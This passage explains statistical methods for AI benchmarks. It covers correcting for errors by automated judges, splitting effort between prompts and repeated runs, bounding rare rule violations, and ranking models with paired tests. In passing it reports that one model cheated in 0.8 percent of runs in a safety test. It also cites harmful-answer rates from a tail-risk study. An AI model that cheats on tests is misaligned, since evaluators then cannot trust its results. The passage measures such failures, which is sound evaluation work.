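Suppose a model complies 70 percent of the time, and the judge wrongly fails 5 percent of compliant outputs and wrongly passes 20 percent of noncompliant ones. The observed rate is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 72.5 percent. A model that complies 50 percent of the time would score 57.5 percent with the same judge, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 15.

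Tool-Veritas, a benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, is a real example. Experts judged 365 of 420 attempts successful. The benchmark wrongly failed 19 of those and wrongly passed none of the other 55, so a is 5.2 percent and b is 0. The observed success rate is therefore 82.4 percent, while the true rate is 86.9 percent.

This calculation needs more than an overall agreement figure. The judge in *WorldState-Bench* agreed with most human raters on 91 percent of a sample of clips, but its errors on the other 9 percent could raise the score, lower it or cancel each other out.

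If a and b are known, solving the equation for p gives

p = (observed rate − b) / (1 − a − b).

For the first example, the corrected rate is (0.725 − 0.20)/0.75, or 70 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper. It assumes that the judge does better than random guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026), which here means that a + b is less than 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If the denominator is 0.2, a 3-point error in the observed rate becomes a 15-point error in the corrected rate.

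In practice, a and b are estimates from outputs that people have labelled. Suppose the judge wrongly passed 10 of 50 violating outputs. The exact interval for b is 10 to 34 percent, so the corrected rate in the example could be from 63 to 74 percent, even if a and the observed rate were known exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected score and a way to allocate the human labels that narrows the interval.

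The correction helps little when the judge misses most violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge for customer-transaction agents found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If 100 conversations contain ten violations and the judge catches each with probability 0.2, it will report none about 11 percent of the time. It may also miss some types of violation every time. The paper therefore argues that a reported failure rate of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some conversations.

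### Errors that averaging does not remove

Averaging over more runs reduces the scatter in a score, but the average approaches the observed rate rather than the true one. In the first example above, it approaches 72.5 percent. This happens even if the judge's errors are random. Such errors can only lower a perfectly compliant model's score, because the model has no violations for the judge to wrongly pass.

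Numerical scores have the same problem when the errors tend in one direction. Irawan and colleagues found that their judge gave higher scores than people did on average, but the gap varied between models. People gave MiniMax-H3 an average of 55.3 and Grok Imagine 1.5 an average of 49.9. The judge gave them 70.7 and 72.9 on the same tasks, which reversed their order. More judging runs would make those averages more precise but would not correct for the uneven gap.

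To find out what the judge misses, Irawan and colleagues damaged 30 real recordings that had received full marks for physics. When they cut out 1.5 seconds, so that objects jumped, the judge lowered the physics score in only 7 percent of cases. It did so in 10 percent when they swapped two 1.5-second segments, and in 55 percent when they made objects appear doubled for two seconds. It never lowered the score of an undamaged copy.

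This is probably because the judge starts with 24 frames spread evenly over the clip, so a short cut looks like an ordinary gap between frames. It can request more frames, but it rarely examined the damaged part closely. When it examined the doubled objects, it detected them in 10 of 13 videos. Showing the judge more of the clip would probably help more than repeating the same check.

### How judge error grows over repeated runs

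Small errors have a large effect on pass^k, which requires all k runs to succeed. Suppose a model always complies, but the judge wrongly fails 2 percent of its outputs at random. The chance that all 20 outputs pass is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67.

If the judge wrongly fails 2 percent of outputs, a perfect model has an average score of 98 percent but a pass^20 of about 67 percent. Judge errors can also raise pass@k. A model that never complies gets a pass@20 of 33 percent if the judge wrongly passes 2 percent of its outputs.

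These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the judge instead fails every output on 2 percent of the prompts, the perfect model's pass^20 is 98 percent. Correcting pass^k therefore requires knowing both how often wrong verdicts occur and whether they cluster on certain prompts.

The judge's error rate also has to be known very accurately. If the judge never passes a violation and its false failures are independent, the true pass^20 is the observed one divided by (1 − a)²⁰, where a is the rate at which the judge fails compliant outputs. An observed pass^20 of 40 percent corrects to 49 percent if a is 1 percent, and to 90 percent if a is 4 percent. Telling these two error rates apart would take hundreds of human labels.

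### Votes, programs and human labels

One remedy is to judge each output several times and take the majority verdict, as *CaliBench* does with three votes. If a judge wrongly fails a compliant output 2 percent of the time, and its errors are independent across votes, a majority of three wrongly fails it 0.12 percent of the time. The perfect model's pass^20 then rises from 67 to about 98 percent.

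Majority voting does not correct errors that the judge makes every time, and it increases errors wherever the judge is wrong more often than right. If the judge had a 7 percent chance of catching the cut in each damaged recording, a majority vote of three would catch about 1 percent of the cuts. Failing a clip after any single negative vote would raise this to 20 percent, but it would also fail more compliant clips.

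Programs avoid random verdicts by applying a fixed rule, but the rule may not match the task. In one case from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708. The program failed the agent because its reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another case, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without starting the returns. The program passed the agent because the database had not changed and no rule required the return.

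Tool-Veritas combines the two approaches. Programs check facts such as whether a file exists or a record has changed, and a language model judges only what the programs can't, such as the quality of a reply. The language model cannot overrule a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts on 95.5 percent of attempts, a higher rate than for any of the four audited benchmarks, though the tasks and models were different. All its errors were false failures, which lower pass^k.

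Human labels are the only way to measure either error rate, but they are slow to collect. The experts in the audit spent 89 hours on 496 tasks, or nearly 11 minutes per task. The sample also needs enough outputs of both kinds, since estimating a requires compliant outputs and estimating b requires violating ones. If a model complies 98 percent of the time, 100 random outputs will contain only about two violations. That is too few to estimate b, although b then has little effect on the average score.

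Using one human-labelled sample to correct scores for several models assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them. On Tool-Veritas, the judge wrongly failed 6 of GPT-4o-mini's 64 successful attempts and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 66. Correcting both scores with the overall rate of 5.2 percent would leave GPT-4o-mini's too low and raise Claude's above its true value.

An alternative in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* starts from human labels on the model under test:

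estimate = human pass rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other outputs − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample).

Suppose people pass 60 percent of the labelled outputs, and the judge passes 65 percent of those and 70 percent of the unlabelled ones. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60 + (70 − 65), or 65 percent. If the judge passes too many outputs, both of its pass rates rise, and the subtraction largely cancels the error. A smaller λ relies more on the human labels, which makes sense when the judge's verdicts predict those labels poorly.

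Human labels also contain errors. In Irawan and colleagues' study, a single human rating of a video differed from the other raters' average by a mean of 15.5 points, while the automated judge differed from the human average by a mean of 22.0 points.

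## How many samples does a benchmark need?

The number of samples depends on what the benchmark estimates. A few hundred prompts with one run each give a model's average compliance with a standard error of two or three percentage points. Estimating the compliance probability of a single prompt to within ten points takes about 100 runs on that prompt. Showing that a model breaks a rule less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 runs without a violation.

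### More prompts or more runs

Suppose a benchmark has M prompts, drawn independently from a large pool, and a model runs K times on each. The score for each prompt is the average of its K results. Repetition divides the sampling variance by K, because the runs are independent. It leaves the prompt variance unchanged, because more runs don't make the prompts any more alike. Averaging over the M prompts then divides the total by M:

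Var(score) = (prompt variance + sampling variance / K) / M.

For example, a model that complies half the time on average might have a prompt variance of 0.05 and a sampling variance of 0.20. The table shows the standard error of its score, first with 100 prompts and then with a fixed total of 500 runs:

| Runs per prompt | 100 prompts | 500 runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 2.2 points (500 prompts) |
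| 2 | 3.9 points | 2.4 points (250 prompts) |
| 5 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points (100 prompts) |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points (50 prompts) |
| 20 | 2.4 points | 4.9 points (25 prompts) |

With 100 prompts, going from one run per prompt to five reduces the standard error from 5.0 to 3.0 points. More runs reduce it further, but never below √(0.05/100), or 2.2 points, the error that would remain if p were known exactly for every prompt. Using the same 500 runs on 500 different prompts also gives a standard error of 2.2 points.

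Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises raising K, the number of runs per prompt, only until the sampling variance divided by K is much smaller than the prompt variance. If compliance probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prompt variance is 1/12 and the sampling variance is 1/6. Compared with a single run, two runs per prompt then reduce the variance of the score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

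Miller warns against lowering the temperature as a shortcut. In the same example, suppose that at temperature zero the model always produces whichever result was more likely before. Half the prompts then always pass and half always fail. The sampling variance falls to zero, but the prompt variance triples to 1/4, so a single run per prompt is no more precise than before, and repetition no longer helps. Ning, Li and Kong (2026) report a similar result in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, where they lowered the temperature of a question-answering model from 0.7 to 0. The rate at which repeated answers disagreed fell from 14.3 to 3.4 percent, but the standard error of their comparison barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.38 points.

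The prompt variance matters only if the score has to apply to other prompts. If a company wants to know how well a model applies the company's 95 guidelines and no others, the standard error is √(sampling variance / MK), and the company can make it as small as it likes by adding runs.

### When a new prompt costs more than a run

Let c₁ be the cost of writing a new prompt and c₂ the cost of one run, including the judging. A budget B pays for M = B/(c₁ + Kc₂) prompts, so

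Var(score) = (prompt variance + sampling variance / K) × (c₁ + Kc₂) / B.

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on K. One is the prompt variance times c₂K, which grows with K, and the other is the sampling variance times c₁/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

K = √( (c₁ / c₂) × (sampling variance / prompt variance) ).

If new prompts are free, the formula gives K = 0, which in practice means running each prompt once. With the variances in the table, the best K is 2 if a prompt costs as much as a run and 6 if it costs nine times as much. In the second case, a budget equal to the cost of 1,500 runs pays for either 100 prompts with six runs each, for a standard error of 2.9 points, or 150 prompts with one run each, for a standard error of 4.1 points. The exact choice of K matters little, since using three runs per prompt instead of six on the same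 budget would increase the error by only about 6 percent.

Ning and colleagues tested this trade-off on agents that search the web and then answer a question from the documents they find. They compared two search methods in three ways, each using about 34 million tokens:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
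| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

Adding questions gave the most precise comparison for the same number of tokens. It was uncertain whether adding questions was also better than repeating answers for the same money, because a test with more questions needs more searches and providers charge less for cached text.

The formula also needs estimates of the two variances, and a small pilot may give poor ones. When Ning and colleagues increased the number of searches from two to five on the same 48 questions, the share of variance they attributed to differences between questions fell from 70 to 32 percent.

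*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B averaged 47.9 percent, with a standard error of 3.0 points, on the 104 banking tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench, the set of business tasks discussed earlier. With 20 runs per task, these figures imply a prompt variance of about 0.085 and a sampling variance of about 0.16. Under the formula, 20 runs would be the best choice for estimating the average only if a new task cost about 200 times as much as a run. But the benchmark also reports pass@20 and pass^20, which can't be estimated without bias from fewer than 20 runs per task.

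Generating video is expensive, so when new prompts are cheap, adding prompts is better than repeating runs. A prompt made of a sentence and a generated first frame may cost less than the clip. A filmed experiment, like the 66 in Physics-IQ, can cost far more, so it makes sense to generate several clips from each one. Human judging adds to the cost of every run. Shorter clips would save money, but *Motion Without State* found that clip length changes the apparent strength of gravity, so a benchmark with shorter clips would measure something different.

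The balance can differ for other goals. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that when you use noisy labels to find the better of two classifiers, one label on each of many examples is better than several labels on each of fewer examples.

 

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, found the opposite for human ratings when disagreement between raters was of interest. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item. *CaliBench* similarly needs 32 clips per scene because it measures the proportions of outcomes within each scene. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends using extra runs for new wordings of the same prompt, with at least three wordings per question and one run of each, because the noise from single runs averages out over many questions.

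### Why five runs on one prompt are not five prompts

A benchmark with 100 prompts and five runs on each produces 500 results. In the example above, treating them as 500 separate prompts gives a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. The correct figure is 3.0 points because runs on the same prompt share the same p, so a hard prompt contributes five low results.

If ρ is the prompt variance as a share of the total variance, the correct variance is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times the naive one. Here ρ is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, so the factor is 1.8. The 500 runs give the same precision as about 278 independent prompts run once each.

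Milletarì and Kundu ran a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs on each. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct standard error was 7.3 points for a wider population of tasks and 2.0 points for the average on those 20 tasks alone.

The simplest remedy is to average the runs on each prompt before computing the standard error. The standard error is then s/√M, where M is the number of prompts and s is the standard deviation of their averages. This accounts for variance both between prompts and between runs without estimating each separately.

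Prompts can also come in related groups, or clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*, which adds the products of deviations within each cluster to the usual variance:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{ic} − s̄)(s_{jc} − s̄).

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s_{ic} is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. If a model tends to pass or fail the questions in a cluster together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. The adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on the reading test DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages. Video benchmarks with several versions of one scene need the same adjustment.

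### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95 percent interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. The approximation is poor for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 percent, as the results of 25 runs on one prompt show:

| Method | 24 of 25 comply | 25 of 25 comply |
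|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88 to 104% | 100 to 100% |
| Wilson | 80 to 99% | 87 to 100% |
| Exact | 80 to 99.9% | 86 to 100% |
| Bayesian | 80 to 99% | 87 to 99.9% |

The normal interval includes impossible values in the first case and has no width in the second. The Wilson interval, described earlier, avoids both problems. The Bayesian interval here comes from updating a uniform distribution over p with the results.

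Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 questions, normal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small samples. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over exact ones, which tend to be wider than necessary.

All four methods in the table assume independent results, so none of them suits 500 results pooled from 100 prompts. Clustered standard errors correct for the dependence, but Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals based on them are also unreliable when data are scarce, and suggest a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

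### Claims about one prompt and pass^k

More prompts can't make up for too few runs when the claim is about one particular prompt. If the model complies with that prompt about half the time, estimating its compliance rate with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus ten percentage points takes about 96 runs.

Milletarì and Kundu connect such claims to benchmark averages with a three-level model. A scenario, such as a bank's help desk, contains tasks, and an agent attempts each task several times. Each task has its own p, drawn from an unknown distribution, and its runs are independent draws with that p. Averaging a task's runs gives an estimate for that task, and averaging these estimates gives one for the scenario.

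The standard error also depends on whether the results have to generalize beyond the scenarios tested. Qwen3.8-27B's averages in the five scenarios of Thinkingbox-Bench range from 45.7 to 64.0 percent. The standard error of its overall average is about 1.5 points if the benchmark has to represent only these five kinds of business, but about 3.3 points if it has to represent other kinds too, because there are then only five independent units.

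For pass^k, they use the unbiased estimate described earlier and derive its exact variance for a task with n runs:

Var = Σ_{r=1}^{k} [C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p^{2k−r} − p^{2k}).

The fraction is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k runs have r runs in common. Groups that overlap tend to succeed or fail together, which adds to the variance. The estimate of pass^2 for the ball and the hump was 0.47. With n = 10, k = 2 and p = 0.7, the formula gives a standard error of 0.21, so an estimate from ten clips is very uncertain.

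In practice, p is unknown, so we have to use the observed rate instead. As Milletarì and Kundu note, the estimated error is then zero for any task that succeeded in every run or in none, even though p may not be exactly 1 or 0. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the exact interval for p runs from 0.83 to 1. Raising both ends to the power 20 gives an interval for pass^20 from 2.5 to 100 percent. Establishing that a task's pass^20 is at least 90 percent would take about 570 runs without a failure.

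The result for each task is a very rough estimate, but an average over many tasks is much more precise because the errors largely cancel. Claude Opus 5's pass^20 of 47.5 percent on the 507 business tasks has a standard error of only 2.2 points.

Milletarì and Kundu also use normal intervals to find individual tasks on which extra training changed Qwen3.8-27B's success rate. They count 164 significant changes among the 507 tasks, which is probably too many. Their method would count a change from 0 to 4 successes in 20 runs as significant, although an exact test gives a p-value of 0.11.

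When runs are scarce, results from other tasks can help estimate a task's success probability. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, estimates how success probabilities are distributed over the whole benchmark, then combines that distribution with each task's own results. A task with three successes in three runs gets an estimate below 100% if most similar results came from tasks that sometimes fail. The method improves estimates for the whole benchmark, but it can give a misleading estimate for an unusual task.

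### Rules that a model rarely breaks

If a model breaks a rule with probability v, the chance of n independent runs without a violation is (1 − v)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on v is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

v = 1 − 0.05^{1/n}.

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 300 | 1% |
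| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bound for 12 runs is lower than the 26 percent implied by the earlier two-sided interval because the bound puts the full 5 percent allowance for error on one side.

A short test with no violations is weak evidence of safety. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs in Gray Swan's tests. A model with that violation rate would have an 82 percent chance of completing 25 independent runs without a violation (0.992²⁵). It would take 373 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

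The bound's scope depends on how the runs are spread across prompts. With 300 clean runs on one prompt, it applies only to that prompt. With one clean run on each of 300 prompts, it applies to the average over the pool, and the model could still break the rule every time on one prompt in 200. With three clean runs on each of 100 prompts, the safe bound for the pool is 3 percent, because violations might be systematic, in which case the repeats would add no information.

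### From a small test to deployment

A violation rate of one in 10,000 is too low for most tests to detect, but it would produce about 100 violations in a million requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them when tested with one greedy output per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent when sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1.

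Such figures require a very accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 at random would flag 63 percent of requests by mistake. But the judge used for Llama flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its errors probably don't explain most of the Llama result.

To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful outputs more often, and then correct for the change. If x₁ to x_k are outputs of the altered model, the estimate is

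v ≈ (1/k) Σ_i [P(x_i) / Q(x_i)] h(x_i),

where P and Q are the probabilities of the output under the original and altered models, and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model produces a particular harmful answer 10 percent of the time and the original produces it 0.01 percent of the time. Each occurrence then counts as 0.001. About 50 occurrences in 500 samples add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001.

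The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, it needs access to the model's activations and output probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on most closed models. A precise rate for one wording may not apply to another, since harmless-looking rewrites sometimes changed the rate by several orders of magnitude.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the separate problem that a deployed model will receive riskier requests than any in the test. They estimate each test request's violation probability v and look at how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases. Their method assumes that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln v for the riskiest request by the same factor.

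Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a v of 0.001 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a v of 0.01. This tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln v by two-thirds, from 6.91 to 4.61. Reaching 100,000 requests takes two more tenfold increases, so −ln v would be 4.61 × (2/3)², or 2.05, and v would be about 0.13. The actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest requests instead of using two points.

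In tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 requests based on a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem, but not to certify a low rate. The forecasts also assume that deployment requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and this assumption fails if attackers adapt or users find new applications.

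### Adding runs where results disagree

In an adaptive test, the results of earlier runs determine which prompts are run again. A simple version runs every prompt twice, then adds eight runs for each prompt whose two results differ. This concentrates the runs on prompts with uncertain outcomes, but it has two weaknesses.

Adding runs only when a prompt's first two disagree misses many unreliable prompts. If p is 0.9, the first two runs agree 82 percent of the time, and the prompt gets no more runs. This method can also bias the average. If p is 0.9 on every prompt and the benchmark averages all the runs it has for each prompt, the expected score is 95.8 percent instead of 90. Most prompts stop after two successes and count as perfect, while the extra runs raise the scores of prompts that had a failure. Averaging only the first two runs removes this bias, and the extra runs can still show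 which failures recur.

A test that only has to find failures can be more selective about what it runs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, choose each run according to how likely the scenario seems to produce a failure and how much harm that failure would do, so an irreversible payment gets more runs than a read-only search. They tested the method on 824 recorded runs of 70 airline tasks from τ-bench. Limited to 50 runs, it found 86 percent of the harm-weighted failures that a perfect search could have found, compared with 25 percent when the runs were spread evenly. The failure rate in such a sample overstates the rate in ordinary use, because the method favors scenarios that seem likely to fail.

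For video, stopping early may be the most useful way to reduce the number of samples. Suppose a model passes a test if at least 18 of 20 clips obey the rule. The model fails at the third violation, so the remaining clips are unnecessary. A model with p = 0.5 would reach that point after about six clips. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) uses this method, called *exact curtailment*, to compare two versions of an agent. Testing stops only when the remaining results cannot change the verdict, so the error rates are the same as for the full test.

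Stopping as soon as an ordinary 95 percent interval excludes the pass mark raises the overall error rate above 5 percent, because each extra look at the data is another chance for a false result. Cases close to the pass mark may remain undecided when the money runs out, so *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) allows "unresolved" as a verdict.

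## How should models be ranked when their scores vary?

One model should rank above another only if the gap between their scores is large compared with the error in that gap. Many published gaps are too small. Suppose one model complies 50 percent of the time and another 55 percent, and each answers 100 prompts once. The weaker model scores higher about 24 percent of the time.

### The chance of a wrong order

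The 24 percent assumes independent results and splits ties evenly. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two scores' variances, (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45)/100, which gives a standard error of 7.1 points. The true gap of 5 points is only 0.71 standard errors, and a normal variable falls more than 0.71 standard errors below its mean 24 percent of the time. The same calculation gives the chance of a wrong order for other gaps and sizes:

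| True rates | 100 prompts | 400 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | 39% | 29% | 19% |
| 50% and 55% | 24% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% and 60% | 8% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, measured how often such reversals happen. They tested twelve models and ten reasoning strategies, or procedures for searching for an answer, on six tasks including mathematics, coding and question answering. They ran each configuration 30 times, and the ranges of scores overlapped substantially. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in 77 percent of runs, and the best model did so in 88 percent. Comparing one run of each strategy would therefore have failed to show the better one ahead about 23 percent of the time.

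If the scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging five runs of each strategy would reduce that 23 percent to about 5 percent, at least for the same questions. Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably narrow the spread. A language model judged the answers on one of the six tasks, so some of the spread on that task may come from the judge.

Ratings can move even more than averages. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, rated five models on contests from the programming site Codeforces. The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns a gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. If player i has rating r_i and player j has rating r_j, player i should win with probability

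1 / (1 + 10^{(r_j − r_i)/400}).

On the same eight contests, MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 in its first run, 1503 in its second and 1483 in its third. The first and third runs differ by 349 points, a gap at which the higher-rated player should win 88 percent of the time. DeepSeek v3.1 rose from 1365 in the first run to 1580 in the third, so MiniMax-M2 was well ahead of it in the first run but behind it in the third. Kimi K2 varied much less, staying between 1919 and 1948.

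The swings are so large partly because a rating can depend on a single problem. In one difficult contest, DeepSeek solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points. The choice of contests and the order in which a model submits its right and wrong answers also shifted ratings by hundreds of points.

Both studies measure reasoning and coding, so their percentages do not transfer to rule compliance. The same arithmetic applies, though, because a compliance score is also an average of uncertain passes and failures. Rankings may be more stable for rules that models break systematically, as most video models did with the impossible humps. Even a perfectly repeatable ranking could change with a new set of prompts.

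### Comparing models prompt by prompt

The calculation of 24 percent treats the two models' results as unrelated. In most benchmarks, both models are tested on the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A *paired comparison* accounts for this by averaging the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt. A hard set of prompts tends to lower both models' scores, so much of its effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

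Let V be the variance across prompts of the difference between the two models' compliance probabilities, and let S be the sum of their sampling variances. With M prompts and K runs of each model on each prompt,

Var(gap) = (V + S/K) / M.

Model C from the earlier examples complies with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the rest. Suppose model D is 5 points better on every prompt, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15. Their averages are 50 and 55 percent, as in the opening example. V is 0, because the difference is the same everywhere, and S is 0.1775. The table gives the standard error of the gap with 100 prompts per model, and the chance of a wrong order in brackets:

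| | One run per prompt | Five runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | 7.1 points (24%) | 6.0 points (20%) |
| Same prompts for both models | 4.2 points (12%) | 1.9 points (0.4%) |

Running each prompt several times helps little when the models face different prompts, because most of the error comes from the choice of prompts. Giving every model the same prompts removes that error, and repeated runs then remove most of what remains.

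Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives similar figures for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. For models that solve about half of them, these are the smallest gaps that would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level:

| Method | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
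| Paired, averaged over runs | 2 to 4 points |

Across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that paired prediction noise (S, from repeated runs) usually exceeds paired data noise (V, from the choice of questions). On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to variation between runs. If it were exactly half, unlimited repeated runs would reduce the standard error of the gap between two models' scores by 55 percent.

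This result comes from tests of correct answers, and it depends on the settings. On a code-reasoning test, most of the variation came from sampling at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total variation stayed about the same. V could also be larger for rule compliance if two models systematically break different rules, and more runs would then help less.

Averaging over runs also makes very small gaps statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models that have a 60 and a 61 percent chance of answering each question correctly. Enough runs will establish the difference, but one point may still be too small to matter to a user. Someone who can recognise a good output among several may also prefer the model with the lower average, as the comparison of pass@k with average scores showed.

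### Why one error bar per model is not enough

Leaderboards often print one error bar beside each model, but no single bar can be right for every comparison, because the error in a gap depends on which two models are being compared. A model E with the opposite pattern to C would have a compliance probability of 0.1 on prompts where C's is 0.9, and 0.9 where C's is 0.1. On 100 prompts with one run each, the scores of C, D and E all have standard errors of about 5 points, but the standard error of the gap is 4.2 points between C and D and 9.1 points between C and E.

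Wang found that such exceptions are uncommon. For most pairs of models with similar scores, the standard error of the gap was close to the standard error of one score. Readers who have only the published averages can therefore use the standard error of one score as a rough estimate, but anyone who has the results for each prompt can calculate the error of every gap directly.

Overlapping intervals, such as those of several models in *CaliBench*, therefore don't prove that two models are tied. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which compares systems that identify the intended meaning of a word, points out that a paired test can reliably rank two systems even when their separate intervals overlap substantially. The paper also reports the reverse, where the intervals don't overlap but the paired test finds no clear difference. This can't happen with ordinary symmetric intervals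 at the same confidence level, because the standard error of the difference between two scores is never larger than the sum of their separate standard errors.

### Tests for one run and for several

The usual paired test for pass-or-fail results with one run per prompt is *McNemar's test*. It ignores the prompts on which both models passed or both failed, since they don't show which is better. Let b be the number of prompts that only the first model passed and c the number that only the second passed. If the models are equally good, each of these b + c prompts is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

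χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level.

Suppose two models pass 50 and 60 of the same 100 prompts. Whether that gap is significant depends on how many prompts each model passes that the other fails, which can't be determined from the published scores. If the first model passes 10 such prompts and the second passes 20, McNemar's χ² is 3.3, and the gap is not significant. With 2 and 12 instead, χ² is 7.1, and the gap is significant.

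For small counts, an exact version calculates the probability from coin tosses instead. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends against this version because it is too cautious, and favours either the formula above or the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The choice matters only near the threshold. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reports a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, where the formula gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. Ranking the models differently depending on the test would be unwise.

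With several runs per prompt, McNemar's test is wrong if it treats every run as a separate prompt. Medical researchers have the same problem when one patient answers several questions. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compares patients' answers with those of their relatives, uses an adjusted test by Durkalski and colleagues. Applied to models, with d_i as the difference between the two compliance rates on prompt i, it becomes

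χ² = (Σ d_i)² / Σ d_i².

With one run per prompt, each d_i is 1, 0 or −1, and the formula reduces to McNemar's. For models C and D on 100 prompts, the differences sum to 5 on average. Their squares sum to 18 on average with one run per prompt and 3.8 with five. χ² is therefore typically about 1.4 with one run, which is far from significant, and about 6.6 with five, which is significant.

Planning a comparison means working backwards from these tests. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5 percent level, a benchmark needs about

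M = 7.85 × (V + S/K) / δ²

prompts. For C and D, that is about 560 prompts with one run each. If each model had its own set of prompts, it would take about 1,560 per model.

Kotawala calls a ranking unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than this formula requires for the gap between the models' scores. By this standard, 11 of 40 comparisons between small open models on an older public leaderboard were unresolved, as were 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions.

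Separating two models takes more prompts when the prompts are related. One MMLU-Pro gap of 6.6 points seemed to need only 432 questions to resolve, but the difference between the two models was concentrated in certain subjects. After Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters, the requirement rose to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains, and 6 of the 9 gaps were unresolved. A physics benchmark would have the same problem if one model's advantage came from a few kinds of scene.

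### Many models, many comparisons

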